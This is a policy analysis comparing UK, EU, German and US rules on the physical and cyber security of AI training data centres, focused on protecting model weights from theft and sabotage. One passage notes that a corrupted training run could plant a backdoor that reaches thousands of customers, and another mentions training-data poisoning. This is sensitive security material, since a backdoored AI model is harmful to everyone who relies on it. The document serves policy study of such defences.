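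Much of the debate in the Lords was about how many incidents operators should have to report. The Bill covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, so near misses count. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed an amendment to delete those words for data centres, and another amendment would have narrowed the definition of an incident across all sectors. The worry is that operators would have to report events that did no harm and were never likely to. The government replies that near misses give early warning and that the word "significant" keeps the burden reasonable. Past reporting figures support its position. Operators in all the existing sectors together reported only 13, 12 and 22 incidents in 2019, 2020 and 2021, which DSIT blames on too narrow a definition.

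The wider wording matters more for training sites than for most others, because an intruder who causes no outage may still be preparing to steal or alter a model. Under the Bill, the operator would have to report an intrusion that reached the door controls but left the power untouched, if its possible impact was significant. Business Quarter's account of the Bill in late November still included security incidents that cause no immediate disruption.

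The government answers the complaint that the law would burden small companies by pointing to the thresholds, which ministers say they set to cover the sites whose disruption would do the most harm. The same reasoning explains why the threshold is ten times higher for sites that serve only their owner, since fewer outsiders suffer when one of these fails. The distinction makes little sense for theft, because a model is just as valuable to a thief whichever kind of site holds it.

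### When the duties might start

The Bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. According to UK Parliament's record of its stages, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. The Lords then amended it. The Commons considered those amendments on 24 November and sent its own changes back to the Lords for consideration on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent, which makes it law.

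The duties on data centres will begin only when ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation after Royal Assent. That legislation will also define a "significant" incident, and ministers have promised to work out the technical detail with the industry. The three-month period for notifying Ofcom will start only once the duties are in force. The government's policy paper gives no dates for these steps, and lawyers at Pinsent Masons warned after the July reorganisation that the Bill could be delayed.

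Meanwhile, the government is encouraging companies to build data centres. It has named five AI Growth Zones, which can support data centres of more than 500 MW and offer faster grid connections and cheaper energy. Clark mentions no security condition on these benefits in the summary of the parliamentary briefing. The voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 offers quicker connections to "strategic" sites that pass its tests, which include environmental standards and investment in skills. Grid connections are among the things developers most need from the state, so ministers could have asked them to protect the models in return. As things stand, a campus in a growth zone could get its connection and begin training models before Ofcom has any power to inspect it.

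## The European Union: network security law and physical resilience law

The EU already imposes the kind of duties that Britain is still legislating for. On 14 December 2022 it adopted two directives, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), or NIS2, covers the security of computer systems, and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers threats such as floods, sabotage and terrorism.

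NIS2 governs both the cybersecurity and the physical security of data centres, because the CER Directive, the EU's law on physical resilience, exempts them from most of its duties.

### Size, category and country

NIS2 applies to companies in listed sectors that are at least medium-sized, meaning they have at least 50 employees or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. It has no megawatt threshold. Data centre service providers belong to the digital infrastructure sector. A provider is an "essential" entity if it has at least 250 employees, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. A medium-sized provider is normally an "important" entity. Both have the same security duties, but authorities supervise essential entities more closely and can fine them more.

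A frontier site may employ few people, but it will easily pass the financial test once it earns rent on buildings worth billions. A new subsidiary with no revenue is harder to classify. EU rules normally count the rest of the group's figures too, which would make a large developer's subsidiary an essential entity from its first day. Recital 16 lets member states disregard the group if the subsidiary is independent in the systems it uses and the services it provides. A subsidiary whose servers run on its parent's management network would struggle to show that independence.

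Only one member state supervises any given data centre or cloud company. Under recital 114 of the European Union directive, this is the state where the company has its main establishment, usually where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. An American company that manages its European security from Dublin would answer to the Irish authorities for a campus near Frankfurt. The Irish authorities could ask the German authorities to inspect the campus.

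### What an operator has to do

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, the same phrase as in the British Bill, but covers more of the company. It applies to the systems that a company uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services", and their physical surroundings, while the British duty applies to the systems on which the essential service relies. The article lists ten areas of work, including risk analysis, incident handling, backups, suppliers, encryption, staff and access control. An incident under NIS2 includes any event that compromises the confidentiality of data, so the theft of a model counts even if every server keeps running.

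The European Commission turned the ten areas into detailed rules for data centre and cloud companies in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024). It came into force on 7 November 2024, according to the National Law Review. Some rules apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", and a company that skips one of these has to record why.

Several of these rules would help protect weights. A company has to classify its data by the confidentiality, integrity and availability it needs, which should put checkpoints in the top class. Administrators have to work on systems used only for administration. Logs have to include, where appropriate, outgoing network traffic and every use of administrator powers, where an investigator would look for evidence that a checkpoint had been copied.

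A company has to store backups on a different network, far enough from the main site to survive a disaster there, and control who can access them. These rules would have helped Amazon's customers in the Gulf, who lost only data they had kept in one place.

The regulation's rules on physical security have three parts:

- **Utilities.** The operator has to protect its systems from failures of electricity, cooling, water and telecommunications. It should consider duplicate supplies, arrange emergency fuel, and guard power and data lines against damage and interception.
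- **Physical and environmental threats.** It has to prepare for natural disasters and for deliberate attacks, and to monitor conditions such as temperature and humidity.
- **Access.** It has to set security perimeters, control the entrances and watch the premises continuously for intruders.

These rules do not specify how high a fence should be, how many guards a site needs or how strong an attacker it should withstand. The operator decides these based on its own risk assessment. After the Iranian strikes, an operator would find it hard to justify an assessment that ignored drones, but it could still conclude that air defence is the state's job. This flexibility suits a regulation that covers both small hosting companies and gigawatt campuses, but it also means that an authority has to challenge the operator's judgement before it can demand more protection.

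The regulation also defines which incidents are serious enough to report. For every company it covers, these incidents include the actual or possible theft of the company's own trade secrets. For data centre companies, the rule on *Significant incidents with regard to data centre service providers* (2024) adds a complete outage, reduced availability lasting more than an hour, and a breach of physical access to the site. A landlord would therefore have to report a spy who entered the data halls, but probably not a thief who used a stolen password to copy its tenant's model, because the trade secret belongs to the tenant.

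Senior managers must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold these managers liable if the company breaks the rules. Authorities can inspect or audit an essential entity at any time, but they act against an important entity only when there are signs that it has broken the rules. If an essential entity ignores orders to fix its security, the authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing the company.

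Each member state sets its own maximum fines, but the directive requires the maximum for an essential entity to be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 per cent. The 2 per cent minimum for essential entities is half the percentage in the British Bill. The percentage applies to the whole group's turnover, so a developer can't lower the maximum fine by giving its campus to a small subsidiary.

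### Does NIS2 cover a developer's own training site?

NIS2 defines a data centre service as one that includes structures "dedicated to the centralised accommodation, interconnection and operation" of IT equipment, together with power distribution and environmental control. "Operation" could cover running the servers as well as the building, and "service" suggests that the operator provides it to someone else.

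Recital 35 therefore excludes in-house data centres. This exclusion appears only in the recital, and EU recitals do not create rules. But courts use them to interpret unclear terms, and this one fits the ordinary meaning of "service". So a developer that owns and runs its campus, and trains only its own models there, is probably not a data centre service provider.

A developer that supplies chips to its own staff might still be a cloud provider, but the argument for this looks weak. Recital 33 describes cloud computing as on-demand, remote access to an "elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and it includes private clouds. A developer's researchers may well request chips from such a pool. However, the directive treats cloud computing as a digital service, which EU law defines as something normally provided for payment and at a recipient's request. The developer has no paying recipient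 when it supplies its own staff.

A better argument is that a developer that sells online access to its models probably provides a cloud service itself, because Recital 33 also counts software offered over the internet as a cloud service. Article 21 would then apply to the systems the developer uses for its operations, including its training cluster. The developer could object that the measures have to be proportionate, and that its customers lose nothing if someone steals an unreleased model. But Article 21 lists managing the risks to a company's systems separately from limiting the harm to its customers, so the absence of harm to customers should not be decisive.

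A group could try to avoid this result by dividing the work between its companies. If a subsidiary runs the campus for its parent, it provides a service to another company, so under Hogan Lovells' reading of the in-house exception, NIS2 would still cover it as a data centre provider. The case is harder if one company owns the campus and trains the models while a sister company sells access to them, because the training company might then provide neither a data centre service nor a cloud service.

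Even so, it could qualify as a research organisation, which NIS2 also covers. Recital 36 describes these as entities that concentrate on applied research or experimental development to exploit the results commercially, for instance by developing a product. This fairly describes a company that trains models for its group to sell. Research organisations are normally important entities at most, whatever their size, and the Commission's detailed regulation does not apply to them. The company with the group's most valuable model could therefore have vaguer duties and face fewer inspections than the landlord of a small commercial data centre.

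It is also unclear whether a company provides a cloud service when it owns the chips and rents the whole cluster to one developer, as Oracle does at Abilene. Having only one customer does not rule this out, since recital 33 includes private clouds, but a lease of a fixed number of chips for several years is hard to call elastic. If the arrangement is not a cloud service, the company might still come under NIS2 as a managed service provider, a category for companies that run IT systems for customers.

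NIS2 therefore probably covers most large training sites in the EU, including those that serve only their owners. Coverage depends on the company's size and business, not on how capable or dangerous the model is. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to secure the most capable models and the infrastructure that holds them.

### Fences, guards and sabotage

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), known as the CER Directive, governs physical protection in most sectors. Each member state identifies its critical entities, which are organisations that provide essential services and whose disruption would do serious harm. Chapter III requires these entities to assess their risks, take resilience measures and report incidents. The measures can include fences, barriers, detection equipment and access controls. The chapter also lets entities request background checks on people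 in sensitive jobs.

Article 8, *Critical entities in the banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure sectors* (2022), exempts digital infrastructure from all of Chapter III and from the chapters on supervision and on entities that matter to many member states. The reason, given in Recital 31 of NIS2, is that digital companies consist essentially of network and information systems, so NIS2 should deal with the physical security of those systems "in a comprehensive manner".

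The fences and guards at a data centre therefore come under NIS2 and the Commission's regulation. This spares operators two sets of rules and two inspectors for the same physical security. The weakness is that authorities that mainly work on computer security must also oversee protection against arson and drones. The CER Directive's procedure for background checks also doesn't apply to data centres. Under the Commission's regulation, operators must check the background of staff where their role requires it, but only as far as feasible, and whether an employer may see a criminal record depends on national law.

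Parts of the CER Directive still apply to data centres. A member state must include them in its national risk assessment and can identify one as a critical entity, which makes it an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size. Article 8 also allows states to adopt stricter national rules.

Companies that supply electricity to a data centre have no such exemption. If a state identifies a grid company as critical, the CER Directive's duties apply to it in full. A pylon outside the campus can therefore come under a different law from a transformer inside it, although the loss of either could stop a training run. Arsonists who targeted Tesla's German factory attacked a pylon outside the site.

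### Germany's megawatt threshold

Germany wrote NIS2 into national law through a new BSI Act, which is named after the federal cyber security agency and has applied since 6 December 2025. Companies have to work out for themselves whether they are covered and then register with the agency. *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Born, 2026) reports that 19,058 organisations had registered by 1 July 2026, against an official estimate of 29,850. The government does not believe that many are missing, because the estimate relied on data from 2019 to 2022. Even if that is right, self-registration can still miss training sites, because a developer that thinks recital 35 exempts its campus will not register, and the agency may never examine its reasoning.

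The BSI Act places extra duties on operators of "critical facilities". They must use attack detection systems and must regularly prove to the agency that they meet the requirements. A data centre that houses IT equipment becomes a critical facility at 3.5 MW of contracted power. A server farm, which provides computing rather than space, becomes one at 10,000 physical servers or 15,000 virtual ones that it runs for users.

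These thresholds come from an ordinance that the interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) wants to replace. Its draft of 26 May 2026, *Verordnung zur Bestimmung kritischer Anlagen nach dem KRITIS-Dachgesetz*, contains the same figures. *New draft KRITIS Regulation sets out detailed facility categories and thresholds*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, confirms that the draft changes nothing for the IT sector. The old ordinance applies until the new one takes effect, according to *KRITIS Ordinance* by the law firm CMS. The security expert Manuel Atug, whom Born quotes, expected the ministry to adopt the new ordinance in the autumn, but there was no report that it had done so by early December.

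The draft shows that the thresholds closely follow the idea of a public service. The general benchmark is a facility that supplies 500,000 people. The ministry assumes that Germany has 1.6 million physical servers for 80 million people, so 500,000 people correspond to 10,000 servers. This calculation makes some sense for web hosting but isn't useful for a training cluster, which may serve no members of the public and still hold a model worth stealing.

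The two 200 MW campuses from the British example might be treated differently. The property company that rents its campus to a developer has contracts for far more than 3.5 MW, so its site should count as critical. It might argue that a single tenant is not the general public, but the threshold depends on power, not the number of customers. The developer that owns its campus has a much stronger argument that its site is not critical. It has no contract to supply a customer with power and runs its servers for itself, while the umbrella act discussed below defines a critical service as one that supplies the general public. If that argument succeeded, the developer would have only whatever duties NIS2 gave it as a company.

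Sites that have only recently passed the power threshold are also exempt for a time from the extra duties for critical facilities. Under the draft, data centres that house equipment are assessed on their contracted power on 30 June, and those above the threshold become critical on 1 April of the following year. A campus that passed 3.5 MW in July 2027 would not count until the measurement of June 2028, and would become critical in April 2029. A developer could train and release several models there in the meantime, though the NIS2 duties would still apply.

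The draft suits AI sites well on other points. It treats linked facilities as one, however far apart they are, if they have a similar technical purpose and common management. A company could not avoid the threshold by spreading a training run over several small sites joined by fibre. If two companies operate a facility together, each is responsible for all the operator's duties. At a site like Abilene, that rule could stop the landlord and the owner of the chips from each claiming that the other is responsible.

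### Germany's umbrella act

Germany wrote the CER Directive into law 17 months late. When the Bundestag was about to pass the bill in January 2026, the industry association Bitkom (2026) noted that the Commission had already opened infringement proceedings. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, cited the recent blackout in Berlin in calling for better protection. According to Schmidt (2026), the act entered into force on 17 March 2026 and adds an "all-hazards" approach to the existing rules on IT security.

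Germany's *KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) adds little for data centres. As the EU directive requires, it exempts operators of critical IT facilities from its duties to analyse risks, take resilience measures and report incidents, though they still have to register. The interior ministry can also declare a facility critical when it falls below the thresholds, but only if the facility matters to a critical service, and one of the criteria is how many people depend on it. The ministry could hardly use this power for a small research centre that trains models for its owner, even if a foreign state were trying to steal the models.

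Parliament has already amended the act, through a statute about false claims of paternity that appeared in the law gazette on 28 July 2026. In posts that Born quotes, Atug says the amendment removed the 17 July registration deadline without setting a new one, and he accuses the government of continuing to breach EU law. The deadline would have had little effect without the new ordinance, which determines which facilities have to register. Atug's point about delay is stronger, because the government also postponed its templates for resilience plans until eight months after the ordinance takes effect. He therefore expects no detailed guidance before mid-2027.

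Parts of the umbrella act could still apply to equipment at a training site. CMS notes that the draft ordinance adds large batteries to the energy sector, with a general threshold of 104 MW and a lower one of 36 MW for batteries approved to stabilise the grid. If a campus sold grid services from a battery of that size, the battery could become a critical energy facility. Its operator would then have to analyse the risks to the battery and prepare a resilience plan for it, but the data halls that house the model would remain exempt.

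### Proposals for change

The Commission has proposed changes to both directives. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications published on 19 November 2025, would let companies report incidents under several laws through one entry point. LexisNexis warns that the package would affect parts of the CER regime.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission also proposed amendments to NIS2, together with a new Cybersecurity Act. The amendments would create a category for "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies would generally be classed as important entities rather than essential ones. An independent landlord with 100 employees and €140 million in rent could qualify, even if its tenant were training a frontier model. Authorities would then inspect the landlord only after signs of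 a problem, so they could miss a theft that leaves no trace. The largest developers and cloud companies would remain far above the limits.

The amendments need the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, and member states would then have to change their own laws. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, still lists the December 2022 version as the current text of NIS2.

The Commission announced the Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025 as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. The Act puts no security duties on operators at present. Permit conditions would be a natural way to add them, since a developer that wants to build quickly has a reason to accept conditions, and a permit can apply to a site that serves only its owner.

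AI gigafactories, planned sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, give the EU more direct influence. They are to be built with public and private money, and in January 2026 the Council changed the rules of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing partnership, to let it support them. A gigafactory that sold computing time would come under NIS2 as a cloud or data centre provider, so there would be no dispute about in-house use.

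As a funder, the EU could also include requirements beyond NIS2 in its contracts and apply them to both the company that runs the building and the one that runs the chips. EU funding rules already allow some calls for proposals to exclude companies under foreign control for security reasons. Such an exclusion reduces the risk that an owner hands data to its home government. To protect against a thief with a stolen password, the contracts would need further terms, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the site or a right for outside experts to test its defences.

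## The United States: sixteen sectors, no separate designation, and partial substitutes

The three largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's ranking are all in the United States, but no federal law sets security duties for private data centres as a class. None of the country's sixteen critical infrastructure sectors is specifically for data centres or AI. Orders, contracts and voluntary programmes partly substitute for a general law or a dedicated sector. Whether a training site has binding federal security duties depends mostly on whether the companies there sell to the government.

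### How the sector system works

President Biden set up the current system on 30 April 2024 in National Security Memorandum 22, which replaced a 2013 directive. Potomac Officers Club's *White House Memo Aims to Improve Critical Infrastructure Security* notes that the memorandum kept the existing sixteen sectors. Each has a lead agency, called a Sector Risk Management Agency, which studies the sector's risks, shares warnings with its companies and coordinates help in an emergency. According to a White House fact sheet (2024), the Department of Homeland Security leads the whole effort, working with its cyber security agency, CISA.

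| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
| Defense | Defence industry |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Health and Human Services | Health care |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
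| Homeland Security, with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security, with Transportation | Transport |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

A presidential memorandum can direct federal agencies, but it can't impose duties on private companies. An agency can set minimum security requirements for companies only where Congress has given it the power. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank American Security Project, is therefore too broad when it describes the lead agencies as having this authority. Electricity companies must meet cyber security standards under a 2005 statute. After criminals hacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration used its existing powers to order pipeline companies to improve their defences. CISA has no comparable power over information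 technology companies. Its main programme for regulating private sites, which covered high-risk chemical plants, stopped in July 2023 when Congress let the legal authority lapse.

Designation mostly brings help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free. ARI adds that the government could put the most important AI companies on its list of "systemically important entities", which get priority for federal resources. It could also secure essential supplies through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president move urgent orders to the front of the queue. That could matter a great deal after an attack on a substation, because a large power transformer can take months or years to replace. Intelligence about foreign hackers would probably help most in protecting weights,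 since a developer can't easily collect it alone.

President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025, but the sixteen sectors remain. His administration also abolished CIPAC that year, the council through which companies and agencies had discussed threats under legal protection. CyberMaterial quotes Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, warning that industry groups working without federal oversight lack government intelligence and immunity from antitrust law. A replacement called ANCHOR-CI followed in July 2026 and lets CISA call meetings quickly when a new threat appears.

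CISA is also focusing less on broad sectors and more on particular assets. According to GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, its acting director, Nick Andersen, wants to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm to safety, the economy or national security. CyberScoop (2026) reported in June that the agency planned to tell operators which assets to protect most, and how. Such advice would suit a training site, where a few storage systems hold most of what a thief would want. But CISA chooses its crown jewels by the effects of disruption, so a storage system holding unreleased checkpoints might not qualify.

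### Are data centres already covered?

The American Security Project states both that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre and that AI data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that frontier models would one day be covered, either by a new sector or by existing ones such as information technology. According to the security company Fortress Information Security, a national cyber strategy lists data centres as critical infrastructure alongside the electricity grid and hospitals.

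Most commercial data centres do belong to an existing sector. The government defines the information technology sector by what companies do, and its planning documents list six functions:

- providing IT products and services
- managing cyber security incidents
- running the system that translates internet names into addresses
- verifying identities online
- providing content and communications over the internet
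- routing internet traffic and connecting users

A cloud company such as Oracle or Amazon clearly provides IT services. CISA's guidance on essential workers during the Covid-19 pandemic also listed data centre operators, including their electrical engineers and security staff. A bank's own data centre supports the financial sector, for which the Treasury is the lead agency. The American Security Project therefore finds several lead agencies for similar-looking buildings.

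The IT sector may not cover a site that serves no one outside the company. A developer that sells access to its models is an IT company by any ordinary reading, but the sector's functions describe what it provides to customers, and a cluster training an unreleased model provides them with nothing yet. The EU's definition of a data centre service raises the same difficulty. It matters less in the United States because the sector has no size threshold or register, and membership brings no general security duties.

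If the two 200 MW campuses were in Ohio, the property company that rents its campus to a developer would probably belong to the information technology sector. CISA could send it warnings and offer to test its defences, and the company could decline. The developer that owns its campus could probably get the same help. If a thief copied a checkpoint at either site, neither company would have broken a duty under the sector system. The system lets the government offer data centres help, but it doesn't let a regulator make them do anything.

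ANCHOR-CI makes the sector's boundary less important. According to CyberScoop, it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so the government could include a developer whose status was unclear without creating a seventeenth sector.

### Standards, orders and contracts

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closest to addressing the theft of models. It calls for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to work with industry on new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Under the plan, data centres that handle the government's most sensitive data should be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Frontier training sites need protection from the same attackers, but the standards are for military and intelligence use, and a developer that trains commercial models would not have to follow them.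 As of June 2026, the government had not yet produced the standards, according to the American Security Project. NIST's draft on AI data centre security also covers commercial sites, but it is not binding.

Homeland Security had already written voluntary advice for a wider audience. Its framework of November 2024 divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure between the companies involved, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Cloud and computing companies should vet their suppliers, control access and protect the data centres, while developers have separate tasks. The division suits a shared site such as Abilene, but a developer can enforce it against its landlord only through their contract.

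Two executive orders dealt with where to build AI data centres. President Biden's order 14141, of January 2025, told the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land for frontier AI data centres. Companies that wanted the land had to plan protection against threats to a site's operation (availability), tampering with its information (integrity) and unauthorised access to that information (confidentiality). The order would have bound only companies that leased federal land, and President Trump revoked it six months later.

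Trump's Executive Order 14318 replaced it in July 2025. The order speeds up permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, and for the power lines and other equipment that serve them. It also makes federal land available and offers financial support, but sets no security standard in return. The agency that owns the land decides whether to write security terms into a lease.

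Procurement rules have more force because a company that breaks them can lose its contract. Cloud companies that sell to federal agencies need approval under FedRAMP, a programme that checks their cyber and physical security. The approval covers the service that the agency buys. A developer might run an approved chatbot for a federal department in one data hall and train its next model in another, and the approval would give little assurance about security in the second hall. A separate 2023 law on federal data centres applies to the agencies' own facilities.

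The defence authorisation act for 2026 could go further. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to write physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it acquires and put them into its contracts. The section covers companies that develop, store or host such AI for the department, and model weights are among the things they must protect. It therefore applies to the developer as well as the owner of the building, unlike most of the rules in Britain and the EU. However, the requirements bind only companies that choose to do defence work, and only once they appear in a company's contract. The department may also decide that they apply to the copy of a model it uses rather than to the site where the developer trained it.

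Section 1543 of the same act requires only a study. According to the American Security Project, the department has until December 2026 to report on how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. CDO Magazine describes its main security programme, Gold Eagle, as a clearinghouse where AI developers, infrastructure operators and agencies share information about software flaws. The White House runs it with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. It began on 14 July, and S&P Global (2026) reports that it uses frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. A training site would benefit if Gold Eagle found a flaw in its management network software, but the programme does not oblige the site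 to install the fix. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their best models. Early access helps officials learn what a model can do, but does not protect the checkpoints at the training site.

State laws on data centres mostly concern electricity. A Texas law of 2025, for example, requires very large new power users to install equipment that lets grid operators disconnect them remotely in an emergency. The law protects the grid rather than the data centres, and the equipment gives an attacker another way to stop a training run. The American Security Project finds that few state or sector rules set physical security standards for data centres. Some states, including California, have AI laws that address the protection of model weights, but these bind the developer regardless of which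 data centre it uses.

The White House published two documents on critical infrastructure in November 2026, but neither announced security duties for data centres. Its *Presidential Message on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience Month* (2026) calls such infrastructure "the backbone of our national defense". According to AiSeek's *White House message ties infrastructure security to energy, manufacturing and data centers* (2026), the message's passages on data centres are about well-paid jobs and the cost of the centres' electricity. Two weeks later, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal computer systems. By early December there was no report that the administration had created a seventeenth sector.

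### The case for a seventeenth sector

Two groups published detailed proposals for a new sector in the summer of 2026, and they disagree about its scope. The American Security Project would designate AI data centres that meet the threshold in Executive Order 14318, in effect those with more than 100 MW of new power for AI. ARI would designate the whole AI industry, including developers, their models and weights, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

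This difference affects protection against model theft. A sector of large data centres would give CISA a relationship with the company that runs the building, but would leave out a small research centre with a copy of the developer's best model. ARI's version includes the developer, so the government could discuss protecting checkpoints with the company that controls them. That sector would also be much harder to manage, because a chip factory, a landlord and a developer have little in common beyond contributing to AI.

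ARI tests its proposal against criteria that CISA drew up in 2021. Under these criteria, a sector's assets must serve a common function, and disrupting them must cause the kind of debilitating harm described in the 2001 statute. Existing rules must also fail to manage the risks, and the sector must stand to benefit from closer coordination.

ARI bases its argument about harm on how many other services now use AI. Banks use it to detect fraud, electricity companies to predict faults, and the armed forces to choose targets. Because a few developers supply the models behind many of these services, a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), likewise argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks.

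Like Jabbour's essay, ARI's argument makes a better case for protecting models already in use than for protecting a site that is still training one. Corrupting a training run could meet the test of debilitating harm, because a backdoor might later reach thousands of customers, but stealing the weights would not meet it. ARI discusses theft as evidence that AI faces unusual threats that existing rules don't cover, which satisfies a different criterion.

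The government has used these criteria to consider new sectors before, and created none. CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy, but Biden's memorandum left both out. Officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI has no regulator equal to its risks, and that training data poisoning and weight theft have no parallel elsewhere. This reply works better against the bioeconomy precedent than the space one, because ARI itself argues that AI has become part of almost every sector, which is the reason officials gave for rejecting space.

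The American Security Project bases its case on "continuity of compute", meaning that data centres must keep working through attacks and accidents, and is particularly concerned about their suppliers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, spent ten months inside the networks of an electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. If a utility like that served a data centre, the Energy Department would lead on its electricity, the Environmental Protection Agency on its water, and CISA on the data centre itself. The think tank wants a permanent body to connect these agencies, map which sites depend on which suppliers, and run joint exercises. This would fix a weakness at training sites, whose operators can't inspect a town's waterworks.

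Some of its other advice would need adapting for training sites. It recommends duplicate systems and standby data centres far apart, so that important services can continue if one site fails, but each standby copy of a checkpoint is another copy that could be stolen. The report also recommends that CISA and NIST write minimum standards that vary with the sensitivity of the work, which would allow stricter controls on copying. ARI asks Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and then develop enforceable standards with the companies. An audit would be valuable even without a new sector, because outsiders know little about how well these sites are protected.

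### Who would lead the sector

Both groups favour CISA as the lead agency. ARI's paper leaves the choice open, but Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote it, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because it already leads eight sectors and is used to problems that cross several of them. An agency with expertise in one industry, such as the Treasury, would have less experience with such problems.

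Other agencies may not agree. Hayden expects a turf war and recalls that the attempt to create a space sector ran into trouble over "trying to find an owner". Every department has to accept the same lead before the president signs anything, and the administration's earlier arguments about AI suggest that reaching agreement could take a long time. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" in the spring of 2026 between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who favour the industry, during which Trump abandoned an executive order at the last minute. The Treasury has also gained influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the contact for Amazon's concerns about safety at Anthropic, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

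CISA is badly placed to win such a contest. It has no seat on the White House's AI task force, though it helps run Gold Eagle. Under Trump, it has also lost about a third of its workforce and cut back its help to infrastructure operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). Former officials and industry leaders quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) fear that it can no longer prepare utilities and banks for attacks that use AI.

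A new sector would add some of the world's most valuable targets to that workload. Krell, interviewed by ClearanceJobs (2026), complains that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre and co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, thinks the agency could lead but says the existing sixteen sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

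The advocates accept that CISA needs rebuilding. The American Security Project wants more money and staff for it, and ARI asks Congress to expand the government's capacity to share threat information. CISA has begun a review of its services that will take about a year, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, as CISA's director. None of this guarantees that CISA will have the staff when a new sector needs them. If the president signed the designation before Congress funded it, developers might get a lead agency with few people to help them.

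### Fears of regulation and surveillance

Critics of regulation worry about what the critical infrastructure label would lead to. *Critical Risks*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, calls the present framework "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task". It argues that the framework's boundaries are so vague that the government can classify nearly anything as critical infrastructure, and that agencies and industries take part with very different levels of commitment. Trade groups, in a letter reported by SecurityBrief US, asked federal agencies to agree on consistent definitions, deadlines and formats for reporting incidents. A new sector would make it easier to apply the federal incident reporting law to data centres, so companies in that sector would have a direct interest in how the agencies respond.

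The American Security Project replies that data centres already face overlapping state and sector rules, which slow construction and favour the largest companies, and that one federal framework would be simpler. It would be simpler only if it replaced the existing rules, and a presidential memorandum can't repeal state law. PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* describes an older idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to write a cyber strategy. Operators would report incidents to CISA and in return receive government help and some protection from lawsuits. ARI doesn't deny that it wants regulation, but argues that developers have good commercial reasons to guard their own networks and can't defend the suppliers and other sectors they depend on.

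Critics of the AI companies object to designation for a different reason. The American Prospect article *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that designation would let companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. Unnamed sources told the magazine that the main effect of designation would be more surveillance of individual critics of AI.

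Some of that monitoring already happens. In an earlier article, Boguslaw described an Anthropic job advertisement that listed activism, alongside terrorism and crime, among the threats the new employee would track. Boguslaw also found that private firms sell reports describing opposition to data centres in the language of counterterrorism. According to Attack of the Fanboy, police intelligence centres also collect information about threats to data centres, which they often already call critical infrastructure. One of these police centres, in Northern Virginia, has treated taking photographs as suspicious behaviour.

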